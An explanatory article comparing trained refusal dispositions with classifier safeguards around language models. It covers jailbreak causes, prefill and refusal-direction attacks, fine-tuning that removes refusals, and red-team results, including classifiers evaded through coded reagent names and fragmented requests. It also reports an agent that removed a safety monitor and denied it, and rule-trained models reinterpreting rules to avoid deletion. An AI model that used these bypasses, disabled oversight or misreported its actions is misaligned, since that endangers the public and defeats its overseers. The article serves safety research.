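# Output classifiers and trained dispositions as separate layers of language model safety

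## What are the two layers, and what does each one see?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some of what it learns could help a person do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers therefore add safeguards before they offer a model to the public, and two of these work during the conversation.

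One layer is a trained disposition. After the initial training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, partly to teach it to decline harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry.

The other is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5, it described the classifiers around the model as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier checks what the model writes and blocks it if it looks harmful. An exchange classifier evaluates the request and the answer together. Developers also look for patterns of misuse in past conversations and ban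 accounts. All the safety layers around one deployed model make up its safeguard stack.

Developers can switch off the classifiers and leave the trained disposition in place. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5 and, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted defenders as Mythos 5. OpenAI turned off its production classifiers to measure the refusal rates in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so those rates reflect the model alone. Developers can also remove both layers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes results for a "railfree" version of the model, which has neither system-level guardrails nor learned refusals.

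### Two requests on their way through

Suppose two people write to the same chatbot. One is a student who wants to know how a virus enters a cell. The other wants help making a virus more dangerous and uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent.

Both requests first go through an input check. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers in its current products review files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected apps as well as the typed message, so a document can trigger a block even when the user's own words are innocent. If a classifier flags a request at this point, the main model never answers it. This can happen to the student too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that in the week of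 Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" caused a user to be switched to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer within days.

If both requests pass, the response depends on the model's own training. The student gets an explanation, while the attacker may get a refusal or a partial answer. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a form of training that aims for a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. A model trained this way can discuss a dual-use topic in general terms and leave out the details that would make the answer usable for harm.

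If the jailbreak works, the model starts to write the harmful answer, and the output check is the remaining safeguard. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an output classifier that estimates at every token, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. When this score passes a set limit, the system stops the answer. It has to act quickly because chatbots display text as they generate it, and nobody can take back a sentence the user has already read. Software faults can also delay the stop. During testing, Sharma and colleagues discovered that an implementation error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

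OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes small classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals while it writes in higher-risk uses. If the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes what it flags to a slower model, which reasons about the content and can block it.

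When a classifier blocks a response, a weaker model can take over. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explained how this works for programmers who have switched on automatic fallback. If the classifier fires before any text has appeared, the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers from the start. If it fires halfway, the text already sent stays and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The reasoning is that a less capable model can do less damage with the same question. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Opus 5 and 5.5 offer no fallback for attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, so those requests fail.

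### The layers compared

| | Trained disposition | Classifiers around the model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The whole conversation, and the model's own reasoning so far | The request, the answer or both, depending on the type; a probe reads the model's internal activations |
| When it acts | While the model writes | Before the answer, and again while the model writes |
| How fast developers can change it | Slowly: more fine-tuning, then new tests of the whole model | Within weeks by retraining; at once by moving the threshold |
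| Whether it survives release of the weights | Yes, until someone trains it out | No, unless the new host chooses to run a classifier |
| What the user sees | A refusal or a limited answer, in the model's own words | A notice and a weaker model's answer, a pause, or an answer that breaks off |

The difference in speed matters in practice. In June 2026, after a report of a bypass, Anthropic trained an improved cybersecurity classifier in about two weeks (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Later that summer it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it over "several weeks", which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Neither change required a new version of Fable. A trained disposition takes longer to change, unless the developer has already trained in an alternative setting.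 For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to work with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can apply to accounts it considers high-risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Whether users can tell that a safeguard has intervened is partly a design choice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that lowered the quality of answers, without telling the user, to avoid helping people develop rival language models. Users protested, and within days the company made the safeguard visible, conceding to Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained the case for hiding it in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and so affect fewer harmless requests. However, a user who gets a poor answer then cannot tell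 whether the model failed or a classifier intervened.

### Where the division blurs

The tidy picture of a model on the inside and a classifier on the outside breaks down with probes. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, started from about the simplest version possible:

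$$p = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at the current token, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled conversations, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. Training the probe does not alter the model, so in that sense the probe is an outside layer. But all its information about the conversation comes from the model's own processing. OpenAI has to train and tune its versions separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. If a jailbreak changes how the model represents a request, it may also change the probe's input.

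The distinction between the layers also blurs because the classifiers are often language models themselves. Sharma and colleagues built their prototypes by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 into an exchange classifier to guard Claude Opus 4, a larger model from the same company. Such a classifier's tendency to judge whether a text is harmful is itself a trained disposition. A classifier and the model it guards can therefore be the same kind of machine. They differ in that the classifier has its own weights, was trained for one narrow job, and does not have to be helpful to anybody. How much protection these differences add has to be tested.

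### How developers measure them

A classifier outputs a score, and the system acts when that score is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold means choosing how many ordinary users to disturb. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin".

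A wide margin leads to more false refusals, meaning legitimate requests that the model declines or a classifier blocks. Average rates can hide large differences between users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could hardly use it even though a programmer might never have noticed the safeguards. Trained dispositions involve the same tradeoff but have no setting that directly adjusts it. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of benign prompts, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, while the rate of safe responses to the most severe prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

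The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a harmful answer reaches the user. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4% against the same model behind the first generation of these classifiers. The rate depends on how the attacks are made and which layers are switched on. Anthropic's tests were automated and used a prepared collection of attacks, and a person who adapts to each failure is harder to stop. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Astra measure the model without its production classifiers, so they describe only one layer of the product people use.

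A universal jailbreak is one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because a complicated project, such as making a weapon, involves many separate questions, and a jailbreak that works on only one of them gives a novice little help. Studies set different thresholds for success, so a report that testers found no universal jailbreak means only that they found none that met that study's threshold. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten forbidden questions and looked for answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions, and their main result for their final system concerns answers comparable in detail to an undefended model's. OpenAI asks whether an attack carries over to "multiple examples".

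### A second chance, or the same chance twice?

Each of these measures describes one layer at a time, but the case for having two depends on how often both fail on the same prompt. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol alone failed to respond safely to 5.7% of severe biology prompts, and that the monitoring system missed 5.2% of a separate set of high-risk biology examples. Because the test sets differ, the two rates can't properly be combined, but suppose they described the same prompts. If the monitor's misses were unrelated to the model's failures, both layers would fail together on about 3 prompts in 1,000. If the monitor missed only prompts that the model had also mishandled, both would fail on 52 in 1,000, only slightly fewer than the 57 in 1,000 that the model mishandled alone.

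OpenAI is evidently aware of this, since it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is a statement of intent, and separate training may not be enough when both layers have to recognise the same disguised request. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) write that stacking safeguards helps to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs. They observed that security guidance recommends stacking almost everywhere, but that nobody before them had measured whether any pair of language-model safeguards meets this condition. In the summer of 2026 it was still an open question whether a classifier stops harmful answers that the model's own training misses, although companies had relied on classifiers to do this for years.

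## How does a trained model refuse, and why does it sometimes give way?

A model that has only learned to predict text seldom refuses anything. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to small versions of two such models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of them and Gemma to 85%, compared with 0% and 2% for the versions the companies had fine-tuned for chat. The trained disposition accounts for this difference. Developers have several ways of producing it.

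### How developers train refusal

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is by imitation. People write good answers to a range of requests, including polite refusals of the harmful ones, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them.

Imitation covers only what somebody thought to write down, so developers add feedback on the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to a request, and people mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting these preferences. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human judges are slow and expensive, so an AI model can do some of the scoring by checking answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's "Constitutional AI". OpenAI has also split its policy into clauses and scored answers on each one.

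These methods train the model on examples and scores, from which it must infer the underlying policy. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the policy directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The developer attaches the relevant policy to each request and instructs a model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it when it isn't in the prompt. A round of reinforcement learning follows.

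Reasoning about a policy doesn't help much if the policy is based on the wrong criterion. Yuan and colleagues show o3's responses to two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. The information would have been equally dangerous in either case, but o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intent.

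Safe completions, the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judge the answer instead. Training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the operational detail, and a refusal that suggests something else. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets a reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ is a safety score between 0 and 1, and $h$ is a helpfulness score on the same scale. Because the scores are multiplied, a detailed answer that seriously violates the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and so earn 0.1. A careful partial answer with scores of 1 and 0.6 would earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative, so the model can still earn a good reward when the full answer is off limits.

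OpenAI compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion model was more helpful. It was also safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

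On 620 biology prompts, 43% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole gap. The general prompts also came from everyday use of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how well the method holds up against a determined attacker. Still, a safety layer is more useful if its failures are less harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer refusals toward constructive alternatives, describes a growing body of work on safe answers that do more than decline.

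### From a list of reasons to a set of values

All these methods need a statement of what the model should do. OpenAI publishes its own, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier revision's section on harm as "fully covering all the reasons" its models should refuse.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Firm safety boundaries remain, but harm minimisation now also means considering an action's foreseeable consequences. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the purpose is for models to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

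The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The values still work as rules of action, whereas Anthropic's equivalent document emphasises character. Mowshowitz's main criticism, a serious one for a document that is supposed to improve judgment, is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

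Improving the document helps only if the model learns it through training. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values, with results to follow. One approach is to teach models why a principle matters as well as what it requires, and there is some evidence that this helps. In an experiment Anthropic published, two models first trained on documents that explained the same preferences about cheese by different values. Both then trained on identical demonstrations of those preferences. Afterward, each model applied the value from its own documents to unrelated subjects, such as art and transportation.

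The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reported that, in the same research, values taught with explanations generalised better than rules alone. Models trained only on rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers studied misbehaviour by AI agents, not refusals of dangerous requests, and hadn't tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, which most commercial models go through.

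### Competing aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most influential explanation of why refusal can fail even after extensive training. It proposes two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because the initial training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it has never learned to refuse.

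They tested these ideas with 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and graded the answers by hand. To check whether conflict between aims made the attacks succeed, they compared attacks with near-copies that lacked the conflict. One attack gave GPT-4 a harmless-looking instruction that was hard to follow while refusing. It succeeded on 22% of 32 harmful prompts, against 6% for its near-copy. In another pair, the attack succeeded on 25% of the prompts and its near-copy on none. These are differences of five and eight prompts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

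The evidence for mismatched generalisation is more striking. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in an encoding that large models learn to read from internet text, but that safety training had probably never used. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests and Claude to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. The more capable models were therefore less safe on this test.

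Combining techniques worked best, and the strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4. For every prompt, at least one attack worked on each model. On 317 new prompts, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Training against known attacks clearly had some effect, since Claude resisted every role-play attack, but Claude remained vulnerable to the others.

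These models are long obsolete, and their numbers don't show how current ones behave, but the argument is less dated. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a common form of safety training explicitly penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the training objective trades safety off against fluent continuation. A larger model trained the same way has the same tradeoff, and it also has more abilities for safety training to cover.

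Later work supports the coverage argument but hasn't settled it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model can resist several attack techniques separately and still fail when they are combined, and reports evidence for mismatched generalisation. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and considers the specific reasons for failure poorly understood. This is partly because outsiders cannot inspect the safety training of commercial models and have to infer its gaps from the models' failures.

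### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues studied where in an answer safety training takes effect. When given harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The researchers then gave the original Llama 2, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal to continue. With the most effective phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. Gemma's fell from 85% to 1%. The models had already learned from ordinary writing that a text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how it begins its answers.

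A short calculation shows why this is fragile. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $h_1$ the first token of that answer. The probability of the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ stands for everything after the first token. If training pushes the first factor down to almost zero, the product is almost zero too, and the model passes its safety tests. The second factor can stay close to 1, which means that the model would carry on with the harmful answer if it ever got started.

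Qi and colleagues found that real models come close to this pattern. They compared chat models with their base models token by token and found that safety training had changed the probabilities of harmful text mainly at the start of an answer. Llama 2's chat version continued harmfully in 42% of cases when the answer already began with five harmful tokens, and in 57% when it began with 40.

Training makes a model likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one. People don't naturally write examples in which somebody starts explaining how to make a bomb, then stops and refuses, so the model has no such examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, and so almost never receives a penalty for continuing one.

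Developers can train a model to refuse more often after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples of a kind missing from Llama 2's earlier training, in which a harmful answer stops partway and turns into a refusal, and trained the model on them along with ordinary requests. The attack success rate fell from 42% to 3% when the answer began with five harmful tokens, and from 57% to 5% when it began with 40. The model lost little of its usefulness. The training helped less against an attack it had not imitated, an automated search for strings of text that make the model comply. That attack's success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from 66% to 19% on another.

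*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that introduces safety training in stages. Across three models, it suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models coped better with harmful openings. This is good evidence that early training methods were shallow and that training can make safety behaviour deeper. Greater depth doesn't help when a model fails to recognise a disguised request, because then there is no refusal to deepen.

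*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models hold more information about harm than they act on. As a harmful answer gets longer, the model's activations distinguish it more and more clearly from harmless text. The difference is strong only when the experimenters insert the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and it is much fainter in the tokens of the answer itself. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even when the information that it is harmful is available inside the model. Researchers would need to test both layers together to learn whether a shallow refusal also makes a classifier more likely to miss the same answer.

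### A single direction, or several

If information about harm is present in the activations, it should be possible to find the part that leads to refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried this with 13 openly available chat models of up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the average activations:

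$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $r$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers selected the most effective one for each model. When they erased this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

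A permanent change to the weights can have the same effect. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84%. The altered version of the largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to only 4% with Meta's default safety instructions, but to 63% without them, and anyone who has the weights can leave the instructions out. Arditi and colleagues also found early evidence that some text-based jailbreaks suppress the same direction, which would mean they exploit the same weakness as the change to the weights.

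Researchers have since revised the claim that there is only one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer, and found that each had its own direction. The similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

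Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect: the model refused more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. Joad and colleagues also computed a combined direction from all 11 kinds of request, and erasing it suppressed refusal broadly. The original claim therefore oversimplified how models represent refusal, but it has held up rather well as a warning about how easily someone with access to the weights can switch refusal off.

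*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a model's internal sign that a request is harmful from its internal trigger for refusing. This distinction matters for layered safeguards because some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the sign of harm intact, so a probe that reads the model's activations might still catch the request. If a disguise works so well that the model never represents the request as harmful, the probe has much less to detect.

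The three accounts are compatible because one describes training incentives, another positions in an answer, and the third internal activations. Together they suggest that refusal can fail in two ways. The model may not detect the harm, as with text in an unfamiliar form, or it may detect the harm but something prevents the refusal. A second layer seems more likely to help when a refusal is blocked than when the harm is disguised, because a good disguise may also get past the second layer.

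### Why later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Further fine-tuning can remove the tendency to refuse that earlier fine-tuning put into a model's weights. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests before this training, 22% after two small updates to its weights, 76% after four, and 88% after six.

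Training on harmless data can have the same effect, though milder. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23% after training on conversation summaries, to 15% after training on database queries, and to 3% after training on school mathematics. Gemma's rate barely changed with any of them, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

The first-token account offers an explanation. Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions differ most from the new examples. When a safety-trained model is fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, the largest differences are at the start of the response, where the model predicts a refusal and the example contains an answer. Fine-tuning therefore has the most effect on the first few tokens, where safety training also had most of its effect.

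Qi and colleagues used this to design a defence that limits how far fine-tuning can shift the first five tokens. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the constrained model gave harmful answers to 5% of requests, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. After the summarising task, the rate was 3% instead of 23%, and the summaries were nearly as good. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply such a limit, but it can't impose one on people who train a downloaded copy on their own computers.

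Of the two layers, only the trained disposition is included when a model's weights are published. It protects the users of any host who leaves the model unchanged, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to remove it, because the edit that Arditi and colleagues describe requires no examples of harmful answers.

### What a trained disposition can do that a filter cannot

Despite these weaknesses, one reason not to rely on classifiers alone is that a classifier can block a bad answer but can't write a better one. Under OpenAI's policy for safe completions, for example, a model asked about car theft may give a broad overview of well-known methods, which is useful to an owner or a journalist, but should leave out specific guidance. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should decline to give even the overview. An exchange classifier could classify the user's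 intent the same way from the same conversation, but it couldn't write the overview.

Models that weigh context can be misled, because the user supplies much of it. Under the 2026 Model Spec, models should treat conversations and stored memories as evidence of what people intend, according to Newsroom America. A convincing cover story also counts as evidence of intent. Yuan and colleagues note that many jailbreaks begin with a legitimate-looking purpose, such as coursework or security research, and move gradually from general discussion to operational detail. Safe completions reduce this problem by giving the danger of the answer more weight than the plausibility of the story, but the model still has to detect that the answer has become dangerous.

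The most ambitious hope is that a model will act on harms that nobody has listed. A classifier looks for the kinds of content that its developer has defined, while a model that understands why certain help is dangerous might recognise a new case. The argument for this is mostly theoretical so far. The cheese experiment shows that reasons can shape how a lesson generalises, but generalising about cheese is very different from recognising a new kind of weapon. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin also noted that, a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

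## How does an output classifier decide, and what does it miss?

A classifier starts from a written list of harms. In 2023, developers mostly had to check chatbot conversations with tools meant for moderating online comments. These tools applied one fixed policy and didn't distinguish between a user asking for something dangerous and a chatbot supplying it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) tried to fix both problems in *Llama Guard*. They defined six categories of harm, such as criminal planning and illegal weapons, and fine-tuned Meta's smallest Llama 2 model to sort text into them. The written policy is part of the classifier's input, so a developer can change the policy by editing that text. The same model can judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, and it reads the reply together with the preceding conversation.

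Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses for this project. Only 166 of the prompts fell under guns and illegal weapons, which also covered chemical and biological weapons. Labelling by hand produces few examples of rare dangers, and experts have to start again whenever the policy changes or a new kind of jailbreak appears.

### From written rules to a score

Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They started with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the classifier should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes cooking, cleaning products and school chemistry. It also includes serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money,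 because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content. Unless the developer adds other classifiers, the model's trained disposition is the only safeguard against requests for help with those crimes.

A version of Claude without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every item on both lists. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms.

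Adding the harmless examples improved the classifier's robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Developers set a limit in advance on how many ordinary conversations the classifier may block, and a classifier that recognises harmless text better can be stricter with everything else without exceeding that limit.

The next step is to fine-tune a language model on these examples. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a model that had only been trained to predict text. A model with chat and safety training made a worse classifier, probably because it had already learned a different definition of harm. For instance, it might classify any discussion of explosives as harmful, even if the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

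The input classifier reads the whole request and gives a verdict. The output classifier has a harder task, because it must judge an answer that isn't finished. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y,\, p_t)$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The other term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. This matches how the system works in use, since a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good.

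In the researchers' tests, an output classifier that produced a verdict in words was more accurate than one that produced a running score, but they chose the running score because it was simpler to use while text was streaming. The system can also stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 had already revealed harmful information by the time the output classifier fired.

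The last step is to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. Those limits have to be strict because real attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and a system flags 0.05% of all conversations. It will flag 50 conversations in 100,000, and at least 49 of them will be harmless.

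### What the first version stopped

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering rewards of up to $15,000 for jailbreaking Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the classifiers protected it. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and about 183 took an active part. Testers knew how the system worked, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted as successes. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on their attempts, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

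None of the 113 reports that testers submitted contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five. Many of the most successful testers exploited weaknesses in the marking, either by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough items on the marking scheme.

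Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what this means for someone attempting a long project. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their best tester, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of partial detail. The success rate per step is then

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

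compared with 0.95 for an attacker with an unrestricted model. Over 50 steps, this small difference makes success tens of thousands of times less likely. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and try again, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

More seriously, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses that much will also block many attacks, so the test showed that strong protection was possible without showing that it was practical.

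The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically with 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. This was the test in which the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic said was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

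The classifiers mainly affected people who asked about chemistry. In a sample of chemistry-related conversations, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had learned too little chemistry to distinguish advanced work from dangerous work.

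For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers, which made jailbreaking slow and difficult but not impossible. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight test questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

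### Why judging the request and the answer separately left a gap

An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss a code agreed earlier in the conversation. For example, some attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Others scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent text. The input classifier saw only fragments, which the model then put back together. Each classifier had too little of the evidence to detect the attack.

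These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% under normal conditions to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. This gives some protection, since a flawed recipe is less dangerous. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

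The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it in batches as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier for this, since it already worked well without special training. They compared designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions at half the detail an unguarded model gives.

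| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

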